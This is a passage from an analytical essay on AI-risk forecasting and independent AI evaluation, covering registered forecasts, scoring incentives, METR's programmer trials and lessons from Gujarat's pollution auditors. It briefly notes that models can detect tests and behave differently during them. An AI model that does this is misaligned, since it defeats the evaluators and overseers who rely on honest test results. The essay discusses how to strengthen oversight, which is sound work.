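Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on differences in worldview. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require many unlikely steps. The concerned forecasters started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and thought that survival would require many things to go right. Eight weeks of discussion about AI produced little evidence for either side about which starting point was better.

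Participants also trusted people like themselves. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The concerned group's most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Such a change would have made no difference to the median sceptic. People may sensibly treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that good evidence has appeared. But if each group waits for its own experts to change their minds first, the two groups can keep disagreeing for a long time.

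Motive is harder to assess. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible influence but did not test for it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses almost nothing by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. On this view, the sceptics' refusal to move suggests that the arguments they heard were weak.

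The point about incentives is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong. The institute chose people who still put the risk below 1% after months of argument in the earlier tournament, which left out the superforecasters whom the arguments had persuaded. Superforecasters have also built their records mostly on political questions that resolve within two years, and they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They may have little money at stake but still care about a reputation for not being carried away by others' excitement.

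The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts after 80 hours of discussion, though nine of the 11 were professional or amateur generalists with no obvious stake in the answer. A developer or campaigner who refuses to change a forecast after a long debate may therefore be no more biased than Blake. Because most of the sceptics had no obvious stake, the project is also a poor test of whether the method works on people who do.

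Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project's results in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The original report's subtitle referred to exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the journal version's subtitle mentions only the method's limits.

Those limits may partly reflect the choice of question. No result due by 2030 can settle what will happen by 2100. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. In the institute's later study of laboratory skills, a single experimental result led more than half of the forecasters to change their estimates of a related risk.

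### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Discussion might work better if participants first criticised their own arguments. In the mock lawsuit, warning students about bias had not helped. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff then told some students that the bias could come from overlooking the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses before predicting the judge's award. The two sides' predictions differed by about $4,700 on average, compared with about $21,800 among students who had not made a list. Of the pairs who made lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

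In another version of the experiment, students wrote the most convincing essay they could for their opponent, but the two sides' predictions came no closer. Someone can apparently state an opposing argument well without applying it to their own estimate. This may be relevant to the 2023 project, where participants summarised each other's views during calls but wrote down counterarguments to their own side's position only in a survey at the end, too late to influence the discussion.

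Listing the weaknesses in one's own position takes ten minutes, so it is worth trying with AI forecasters. It may do less for people who have defended a position for years than for students who have just been given one. Agreement is also useful only if it makes forecasts more accurate. Two opponents who both criticise their own positions may settle on a date between their original ones, and AI may still reach dangerous capabilities earlier or later than either expected.

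### A joint statement without a test

In November 2025, opponents in the best-known public dispute about AI timelines published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped to write *AI 2027*. Their opponents were the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

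Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do more or less everything people can, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, that nobody had solved alignment, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company. They supported more transparency and outside auditing.

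Because the two sides disagree so much, these policy recommendations are more persuasive than they would be from either side alone. A reader can see a case for auditing without deciding who is biased about the date. But the essay involved no joint study and no arbiter, so it is not an adversarial collaboration in Kahneman's sense.

Adversarial collaboration helps rule out some bad cruxes. Both sides expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, so neither has to change its mind now that AI has largely done so. They would learn more from measuring something for which their predictions differ, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research or how often it can do a whole job without help.

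### A collaboration on one threshold date

Adversarial collaboration would suit a dispute about one dangerous capability threshold better than a dispute about 2100, because the opponents would get an answer within a few years. Biology is a good subject because developers and campaigners have fairly clearly opposed stakes there. They might forecast whether, by the end of 2028, access to any model will at least double the share of novices who complete the three laboratory tasks that Hong and colleagues used, compared with internet access alone.

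Before running the test, the two sides would have to agree on who counts as a novice, how long participants get, whether the safety classifiers are off, and how much training participants receive in using the model. The campaigner would push for strong elicitation and the developer for a fair comparison group, and the test needs both.

Each forecaster would then list the weaknesses in their own case and privately give the arbiter a probability. They would also choose an earlier result as a crux, such as whether a trial in 2027 finds that AI makes novices at least 50% more likely to complete one of the tasks. Suppose their answers were these:

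| | Campaigner | Developer's employee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Chance that the 2027 trial finds the effect | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of a crossing if it does | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Chance of a crossing if it doesn't | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

These invented forecasts are consistent, since 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 and 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 15 = 20. The gap between the two forecasters halves, from 50 points to 25, whatever the trial finds. The crux narrows the gap much more than the METR question does because they disagree strongly about whether it will happen and would react to it in much the same way. If no proposed crux produces a table like this one, they will know before spending any money that the trial won't settle their dispute.

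The arbiter should be someone both sides accept and neither employs, funded by both sides or by an organization with no position on AI risk. The arbiter would hold the data, rule on unclear cases and publish the original forecasts beside the revised ones. If the campaigner had promised to lower their forecast to 40% but kept it at 70%, readers would see that. Before the trial began, the developer would have to give up any right to veto publication.

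The main obstacle is cost. So few novices completed all three tasks in the original trial that a new one would need about 320 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. That is roughly four times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues recruited. The opponents could save money by measuring progress on single tasks, which more people complete, but they would first have to agree on how much progress counts as crossing the threshold. They would also need to work quickly, because a year-long trial would test models that developers had already replaced. Kahneman's rules call for deadlines anyway, because delay causes discord.

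## Forecasts registered in advance and scored

A forecaster who can't find an opponent willing to run a joint study can still make a *pre-registered forecast* by publishing the forecast, and the rules for settling and scoring it, before anyone can know the result. Registration makes it harder to decide afterwards what counted as crossing the threshold, and scoring penalizes wrong forecasts. Both depend on rules that leave little room for argument, and questions about AI need more rules than most people expect.

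### What to fix beforehand

A registered forecast has to state how much elicitation the testers will use, including how many attempts the model gets at each problem. The AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose respondents predicted test scores fairly well, included a question about the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model, but Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they did not count it because the model had five attempts at each problem. They accepted only single attempts, since programmers at work can't see the hidden tests used to pick the best of the five. A forecaster who assumed that multiple attempts were allowed would have been predicting a different number.

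A forecasting question also has to identify the version of the test. Epoch AI notes that a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, the computer-use test, halfway through the year that people were forecasting. For Cybench, the hacking test, the organisers specified the original 40 tasks. But Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, points out that Anthropic ran only 39 of them to get its score of 82%.

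The date of each forecast matters because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Before 2025 began, o3's reported score on FrontierMath, the mathematics test, had already passed the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. Anybody who answered after the announcement had a large advantage.

For a dangerous capability threshold, the registration must also specify whether unreleased models count. An unreleased model may cross the threshold before any public model does, and outsiders may not be able to check whether it has. The remaining items to register are who will judge the result, how the forecast will be scored, and a commitment to publish regardless of the outcome.

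A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that it would be useful to register forecasts of whether AI will outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace for some two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. When they supposed that AI had outdone human researchers on the month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. That result would therefore remove most of their disagreement about the speed of research, and testers could look for it. The threefold question is harder to settle because it relies on a theoretical panel of experts to compare models. METR also saw signs that participants had understood the survey's carefully written definitions differently.

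Here is what a complete registration of the research-project question might look like, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI model outdo experienced researchers on month-long AI research projects by 31 December 2028? |
| What counts as yes | On at least 15 of 20 projects, most of three expert graders prefer the model's work to that of a researcher with three years' experience, without knowing which is which |
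| Models covered | The strongest model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will each let the testers use, released or not |
| Test | 20 unpublished projects, sealed by 30 June 2028 and tested from July to December |
| Elicitation | Each company may supply its own tools. The model gets three attempts per project and must itself choose which to submit. Running it may cost up to five times the researcher's pay |
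| Who rules | Three people named in the registration, with no income from AI developers or campaign groups, by 31 March 2029 |
| If the test changes or cannot run | The panel applies the definition above to the closest evidence available. If it cannot decide, it voids the question and publishes its reasons |
| Forecast | 35%, recorded on 15 January 2027. Revisions appear beside this figure and do not replace it |
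| Scoring | Brier score of the first forecast. The forecaster deposits $100,000 and forfeits that sum multiplied by the score |
| Stake | The forecaster works for an AI developer and owns shares in it |
| Publication | A public archive holds this registration from today. The panel publishes its ruling, the score and the test records whatever the result |

The pass mark is 15 because a model exactly as good as the researchers would win at least 15 projects only about 2% of the time. With a pass mark of 11, it would pass by luck 41% of the time. The cost limit follows Anthropic's definition of competitive cost. The forecaster loses $42,250 (0.65² × $100,000) if the answer is yes and $12,250 if it is no.

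### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine offers a comparison of results from before and after researchers began registering trials in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 in advance, and 17 of these (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. They had registered all 25 later trials, naming the main outcome in advance, and two of these (8%) found a significant benefit on it.

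Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered main outcome, the researchers could have presented that benefit as the main finding, and nearly half of the trials might have looked successful. Commercial stakes remained, since companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

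Psychology shows a similar contrast. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary articles with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anybody knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary articles. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt.

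The journal's advance decision to publish may matter more than the registration. Other psychologists matched 193 studies that had a registered plan but no such decision with 193 similar unregistered studies. Results were positive in 69% of the registered studies and 68% of the unregistered ones.

Researchers also depart from their registered plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 registrations with the published articles and found that more than half of the studies had dropped a hypothesis and more than half had added one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) documented 58 misreported medical trials in leading journals. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the articles on the 67 trials they checked omitted 354 outcomes specified in advance and added 357 new ones without disclosure.

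A forecaster who registers ten threshold dates and later writes only about the six that came true would be reporting selectively in much the same way. Somebody else therefore has to keep the full list and compare it with what the forecaster publishes. None of this evidence concerns AI forecasts, but choosing the most convenient outcome afterwards is at least as easy when the outcome is a vaguely worded capability.

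### When the Brier score rewards honesty

For the squared gap in a Brier score, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *r*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other term is zero only when *r* equals *q*, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should report their real belief. Someone who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 30% and a worse score of 0.22 if they report 40%.

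That difference is small, so even a modest outside gain can outweigh it. Suppose the forecaster pays *w* times the Brier score and gains *s* for each unit of stated probability, meaning that moving the forecast from 0 to 1 is worth *s*. As with the dates discussed earlier, the most profitable forecast is

*r* = *q* + *s* / (2*w*)

except that the forecaster has to stop at 0 or 1.

Suppose a campaigner believes the probability is 30% and gains $20,000 per unit, or $200 for each percentage point. If *w* is $100,000, the campaigner does best by publishing 40%, because the extra ten points bring in $2,000 and add only $1,000 to the expected penalty. If *w* is $10,000, the formula gives 130%, so the campaigner publishes 100%, which brings in an extra $14,000 and adds $4,900 to the expected penalty. The public would then see a registered, scored forecast of certainty from someone who thinks the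 event will probably not happen. A developer's employee with the same belief and an equal stake in a low figure would publish 20% in the first case and zero in the second.

To keep the lean below some limit *d*, the penalty *w* must be at least *s*/(2*d*).

| Largest acceptable lean | Penalty needed | If *s* is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 times *s* | $100,000 |
| 5 points | 10 times *s* | $200,000 |
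| 1 point | 50 times *s* | $1 million |

No finite penalty removes the lean entirely. Penalties large enough to keep it small are conceivable for an individual with a small stake, but not for a large developer. If moving investors from disbelief to certainty were worth $1 billion to a company, limiting its lean to five percentage points would take a penalty of $10 billion. Halving the stake reduces the lean as much as doubling the penalty, and will usually be cheaper.

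The calculation also assumes that forecasters know what they believe. Someone who has talked themselves into 40% will report it honestly and score worse for the error without understanding why. Larger prizes may not help, since raising the prize tenfold made no clear difference to the debaters' bias.

Scores could show forecasters their bias, but only over a very long record. If events that a forecaster rates at 40% happen 30% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 180 independent questions. No developer has nearly that many capability thresholds. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and settles forecasting questions automatically, because judging AI forecasters takes so many of them. The system could also give human forecasters longer records, though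 mostly on subjects in which they have no stake.

### When the company controls the answer

Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast whether OpenAI would report by the end of the year that a model had reached High on persuasion, before any safeguards. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its safety framework with one that left out persuasion, so the organisers had to void the question and nobody received a score for it. Binksmith and colleagues report that OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

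A company could avoid a High rating by dropping the category, as OpenAI did, though nothing suggests that this was OpenAI's reason. A forecaster would have no protection against this unless the registration included a rule for what happens when a category is dropped.

In May 2025 the organisers expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks unsettled as well, because OpenAI's new framework tracked those abilities differently. They eventually ruled that the answer was yes, which was sensible because OpenAI had by then treated a model as High in biology. But they chose the rule for settling the question when they already knew what answer it would give. The ruling gave any respondent who had said 30% a poor score instead of no score.

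People who judge forecasting contests can also have a stake in the results. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of rulings and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Most of the questions had numerical answers, which left little room for favouritism. An outside judge would be safer for a question about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

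### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a respected forecaster registers a 60% chance that a company's next model will cross the higher biological threshold in 2027. In response, the company removes virology papers from the training data, and the model doesn't cross. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36, while a complacent colleague who said 10% gets 0.01. The warning may have been right, and it led the company to reduce the risk, but it hurt the forecaster's record. Even a short delay can have this effect. If a company postpones training by six weeks, as Anthropic has just done, a crossing expected in December may come in January, too late to count.

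One solution is to ask what the model can do before the company adds safeguards, as the persuasion question did. This accounts for filters the company adds afterwards, but not for changes to the training itself. Another solution is a conditional forecast, such as "60% if the company trains the model as it now plans to", which the referee voids if the plans change. This is fairer to the forecaster, but the voided questions will tend to be the ones where somebody acted on the warning, so the scored record will consist mostly of warnings that companies ignored.

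### Questions nobody can score for decades

Scoring influences forecasters less when the result is years away. To someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a $100,000 penalty due in ten years is worth about $38,600 today. The campaigner who would publish 40% if the penalty were immediate will publish 56% if it is due in ten years.

*Reciprocal scoring* is meant to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Two groups of skilled forecasters study the same question separately, and each member predicts the other group's median answer. Within weeks, the organisers can reward whoever comes closest. If a forecaster has no special information and expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully, their best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer and submit it.

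The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is right. A forecaster who believes 30% but expects the other group to settle on 10% does best by entering 10%, and anything only that forecaster knew is lost. If both groups work for AI developers and share a bias, the scoring will reward people for reproducing it. The group whose forecast is being predicted should therefore have little stake in the answer. Superforecasters are the obvious choice, but they have tended to predict AI advances later than they happened, and reciprocal scoring would reproduce that error too.

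Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel how the panel's votes would divide between several scenarios of AI progress, then reported those shares as if they were probabilities. If every member thinks one scenario has a 55% chance, all of them may vote for it, giving it a vote share of 100%. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

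### The programmer trial

METR collected forecasts in advance for its 2025 trial of how much AI speeds up skilled technical work, a question close to the AI research threshold. Experienced programmers in the trial were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result.

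| Forecaster | Predicted effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| Actual result | 19% longer |

The economists, most of them academics, were wrong by almost exactly the same amount as the machine-learning experts, who included staff of frontier AI companies and might be expected to exaggerate what AI can do. A stake in AI is therefore a poor explanation for the error. Without forecasts on record, many of these people might have said afterwards that they had predicted the slowdown.

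About a third of the experts could earn up to $100 and the rest up to $50, minus an amount that grew with their squared error. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is flawed because the payment could not fall below zero. Once an error wipes out the payment, a larger one costs the expert nothing more, so an honest answer isn't always the most profitable. The small prizes are a bigger limitation. By the earlier formula, a $50 prize keeps the lean under five points only if the forecaster's stake is below $5.

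METR's second trial shows why a forecast's wording should name a particular experiment. The trial began in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were compatible with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

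Someone who had registered a forecast that "AI will speed up programmers in 2025" could now argue about whether it came true. But the experts forecast the result of the first trial, so their forecasts were wrong regardless of what later tools can do.

METR has since turned to surveys. Respondents to one published in May thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and they forecast a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR can repeat the question next spring, but the answers will show only whether people feel that AI helps them that much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between AI's felt and measured effects, gave lower figures than any other group.

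### Who registers forecasts now

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026. It closed on 25 January and covers test scores, company revenues, uplift and public opinion, so most answers will be known within weeks. As in 2025, respondents could skip any question. That makes the survey easier to fill in, but people may avoid questions that would reveal their bias.

Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in the first survey and later graded them publicly. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for most test scores and much too low for revenue. She predicted $17 billion for three AI companies, which reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the revenue error may have come from the organisers' starting figure, which was probably too low, so starting figures are also worth checking before forecasts are registered.

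Cotra gives a 10% chance that AI research will be almost fully automated in 2026. She defines this as the leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than 25%. The definition is exact, but no company will dismiss its staff to test it, so somebody will have to estimate the answer. Cotra plans to rely on friends who know current AI well to judge some of her other predictions.

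She also listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September seems to have proved that prediction wrong, which would account for the one miss she expected.

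Among developers, Anthropic comes closest to this practice with its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic records the outcome of each goal and keeps an archive of old versions. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for part of its experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of that work, although it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It also retired a goal on alignment while it reconsidered which goals were useful.

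This is more open than most organisations are, and readers can see where the company missed a date. But Anthropic itself sets, changes and grades the goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments", while accepting that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The goals are also plans for Anthropic's own work, which it largely controls, not forecasts of what its models will be able to do.

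The roadmap contains one such forecast. Anthropic believes it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic gives no probability, so it will be able to defend the statement equally well whether or not this happens. OpenAI's 2025 warnings about biology and cybersecurity had the same problem. A developer could fix this in one line, for example by writing "30% by 30 June 2027" and naming an outsider to judge the outcome.

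## Separating testers from those with a stake in the result

Having an outsider test a model or judge a forecast achieves little if the company chooses, pays and can replace that outsider. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution auditors, and an experiment there is the best available evidence on how to fix it.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements,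 so some auditors probably didn't take them.

With the regulator's help, the economists changed the system for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The factory paid, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
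| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 40,000 or 35,000 |

Towards the end, the engineers repeated measurements at factories under both systems. Under the usual system, auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of the factories. A made-up figure attracts little attention in that range, and only 19% of the engineers' readings fell there. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks.

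Under the new system, that gap shrank to about 5 points. Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the checks.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the penalties imposed by the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a penalty was likely. An honest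 finding that a model has crossed the AI research threshold may therefore change little at Anthropic, whose framework makes pausing optional in most situations.

The economists tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The parts probably depend on each other. Auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned at random. The trial also lasted only two years, and the checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

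AI test results could be checked for the same cluster just below the limit. If dozens of results from several developers mostly fell just short of their thresholds, that would be a reason to suspect the measurements. A single result near a threshold, such as the 1.97-times acceleration that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures, does not prove bias.

### Who picks the tester

AI developers usually pick their own evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choices but objects that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators. For formal reviews of its risk reports,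 Anthropic also excludes reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates at the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

Who chooses the tester can matter even if every tester is honest. Suppose five testers each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, independently of the others. If the developer can find out how all five would judge the model before hiring one, it can hire a tester who would clear the model whenever there is at least one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If someone else picks one of the five at random, the chance that the model is cleared is 20%.

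*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. To keep AI companies from shopping for testers in the same way, the paper proposes that an independent administrator assign testers under published rules. A company could object to a tester's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement.

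A lottery works less well when there are few testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. If these organisations all think alike, it makes little difference which one the administrator draws.

### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Credits are weaker support than a grant because the company can withdraw them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a tester with a philanthropic grant as controlling its own resources for the period of the grant, but a tester with a company's credits as only partly in control. This is a sensible measure of dependence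 on developers, but it leaves out the donor's own interest in the result.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, also sells a monitoring product called Watcher, advertised on the same website as its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evidence that models misbehave could increase demand for Watcher. US law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI testers would affect Accenture as well as Apollo, since Accenture is a consultancy with many other services to offer developers.

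Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. A tester could then upset one company without losing its income. But several companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the results, so the fees would have to be compulsory to remove that threat. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees since 1992 that fund the regulator's review of their products, and a company can't withhold its fees because a review went badly.

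The fund also has to pay enough. Gujarat's auditors had little chance of doing honest work when their fees didn't cover its cost. AI testers can have the same problem with time, because developers sometimes give them only a few days before a release. A tester without time to try a second elicitation method may report that a model is safe even if they have no wish to please the developer.

### Who sets the question

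Anthropic wrote the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and chose its evidence, and METR then judged whether that evidence supported the conclusions. By the time METR could object that the staff survey used the wrong question, the staff had already answered it. METR also lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to closely examine Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated those fields.

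The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that would give testers more control. Testers would get enough access, computing power and time to do a thorough job, and would decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. At a minimum, they must be able to ask the model their own questions, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings.

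Designing an evaluation gives a team less independence if others control the resources needed to run it. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI and found that teams which designed their own evaluations but relied on others for computing power, data or model access were never more than partly independent. They describe a similar division of work in a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. If the leading institutes had done a poor job of drawing out the models' capabilities, good Kenyan tasks could not have made up for it.

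Apollo Research argues that testers should also see models while the developer is still building them. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger may depend as much on the developer's monitoring as on the model. Models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Gujarat's auditors had a similar problem. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters just for that day.

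Writing down the tests beforehand would also help. Under the scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, testers would compete for work by submitting a plan that states the question, the model version and the methods. They could still investigate surprising results but would have to report those findings separately.

### Who checks a sample of the work

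Nobody routinely repeats AI testers' work the way the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' work in Gujarat. The same paper proposes that an oversight body examine a random sample of assessments, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. A protected part of the pooled fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original tester could veto them.

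Rechecking only 20% of assessments would be too little for AI. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year. If checkers visited each factory with a 20% probability, a team with 15 factories would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding every check that year (0.8¹⁵). An AI tester that completes three assessments a year would have a 51% chance (0.8³). With so few assessments, a checker should probably repeat nearly all of the important ones.

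Repeating a dangerous-capability test is also harder than measuring smoke again, because a checker who uses the same weak elicitation will miss the same abilities. Forensic laboratories use another method, slipping samples with known answers into the normal workload. An overseer of AI testing could do the same by giving the tester a model whose abilities another team had already studied intensively, and seeing whether the tester found them.

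Gujarat's accuracy payments would be harder to apply to AI testing. They rewarded auditors for matching the engineers' readings, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating pollution. A bonus for each danger an AI tester finds would reward false alarms. A bonus for matching a second tester's findings would avoid that, but where both testers have to use judgement, it might just teach them to agree.

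### Who can block publication

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review or block its publication entirely. If Anthropic removed anything, METR could say so. Anthropic did neither, even though METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. METR described the process as a pilot and said it aimed to allow only redactions in future agreements.

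If companies can veto outside reviews, the published record can be misleading. Suppose outsiders write ten favourable reviews and ten critical ones, and companies block five of the critical ones. Two-thirds of the published reviews will then be favourable, compared with half of those written. Reviewers may also soften a criticism before the company sees it, to avoid a veto.

Another of METR's terms made the veto less dangerous. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so if the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. Such permission is almost no burden on the developer and could be a condition of every outside test.

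The formal terms have since improved. Under the framework in force since July, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They must also say whether any redactions matter to their disagreements with the company. In October Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and announced that METR would publish its results. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment that month, however, so readers could see the conclusion but had little means of checking it.

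Close access brings its own risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over a tester's notes and records could undermine the assessment. It also suggests rotating testers so they don't become too familiar with one company. Rotation may help, but it is a weak defence on its own, since Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a factory and their reports were still false.

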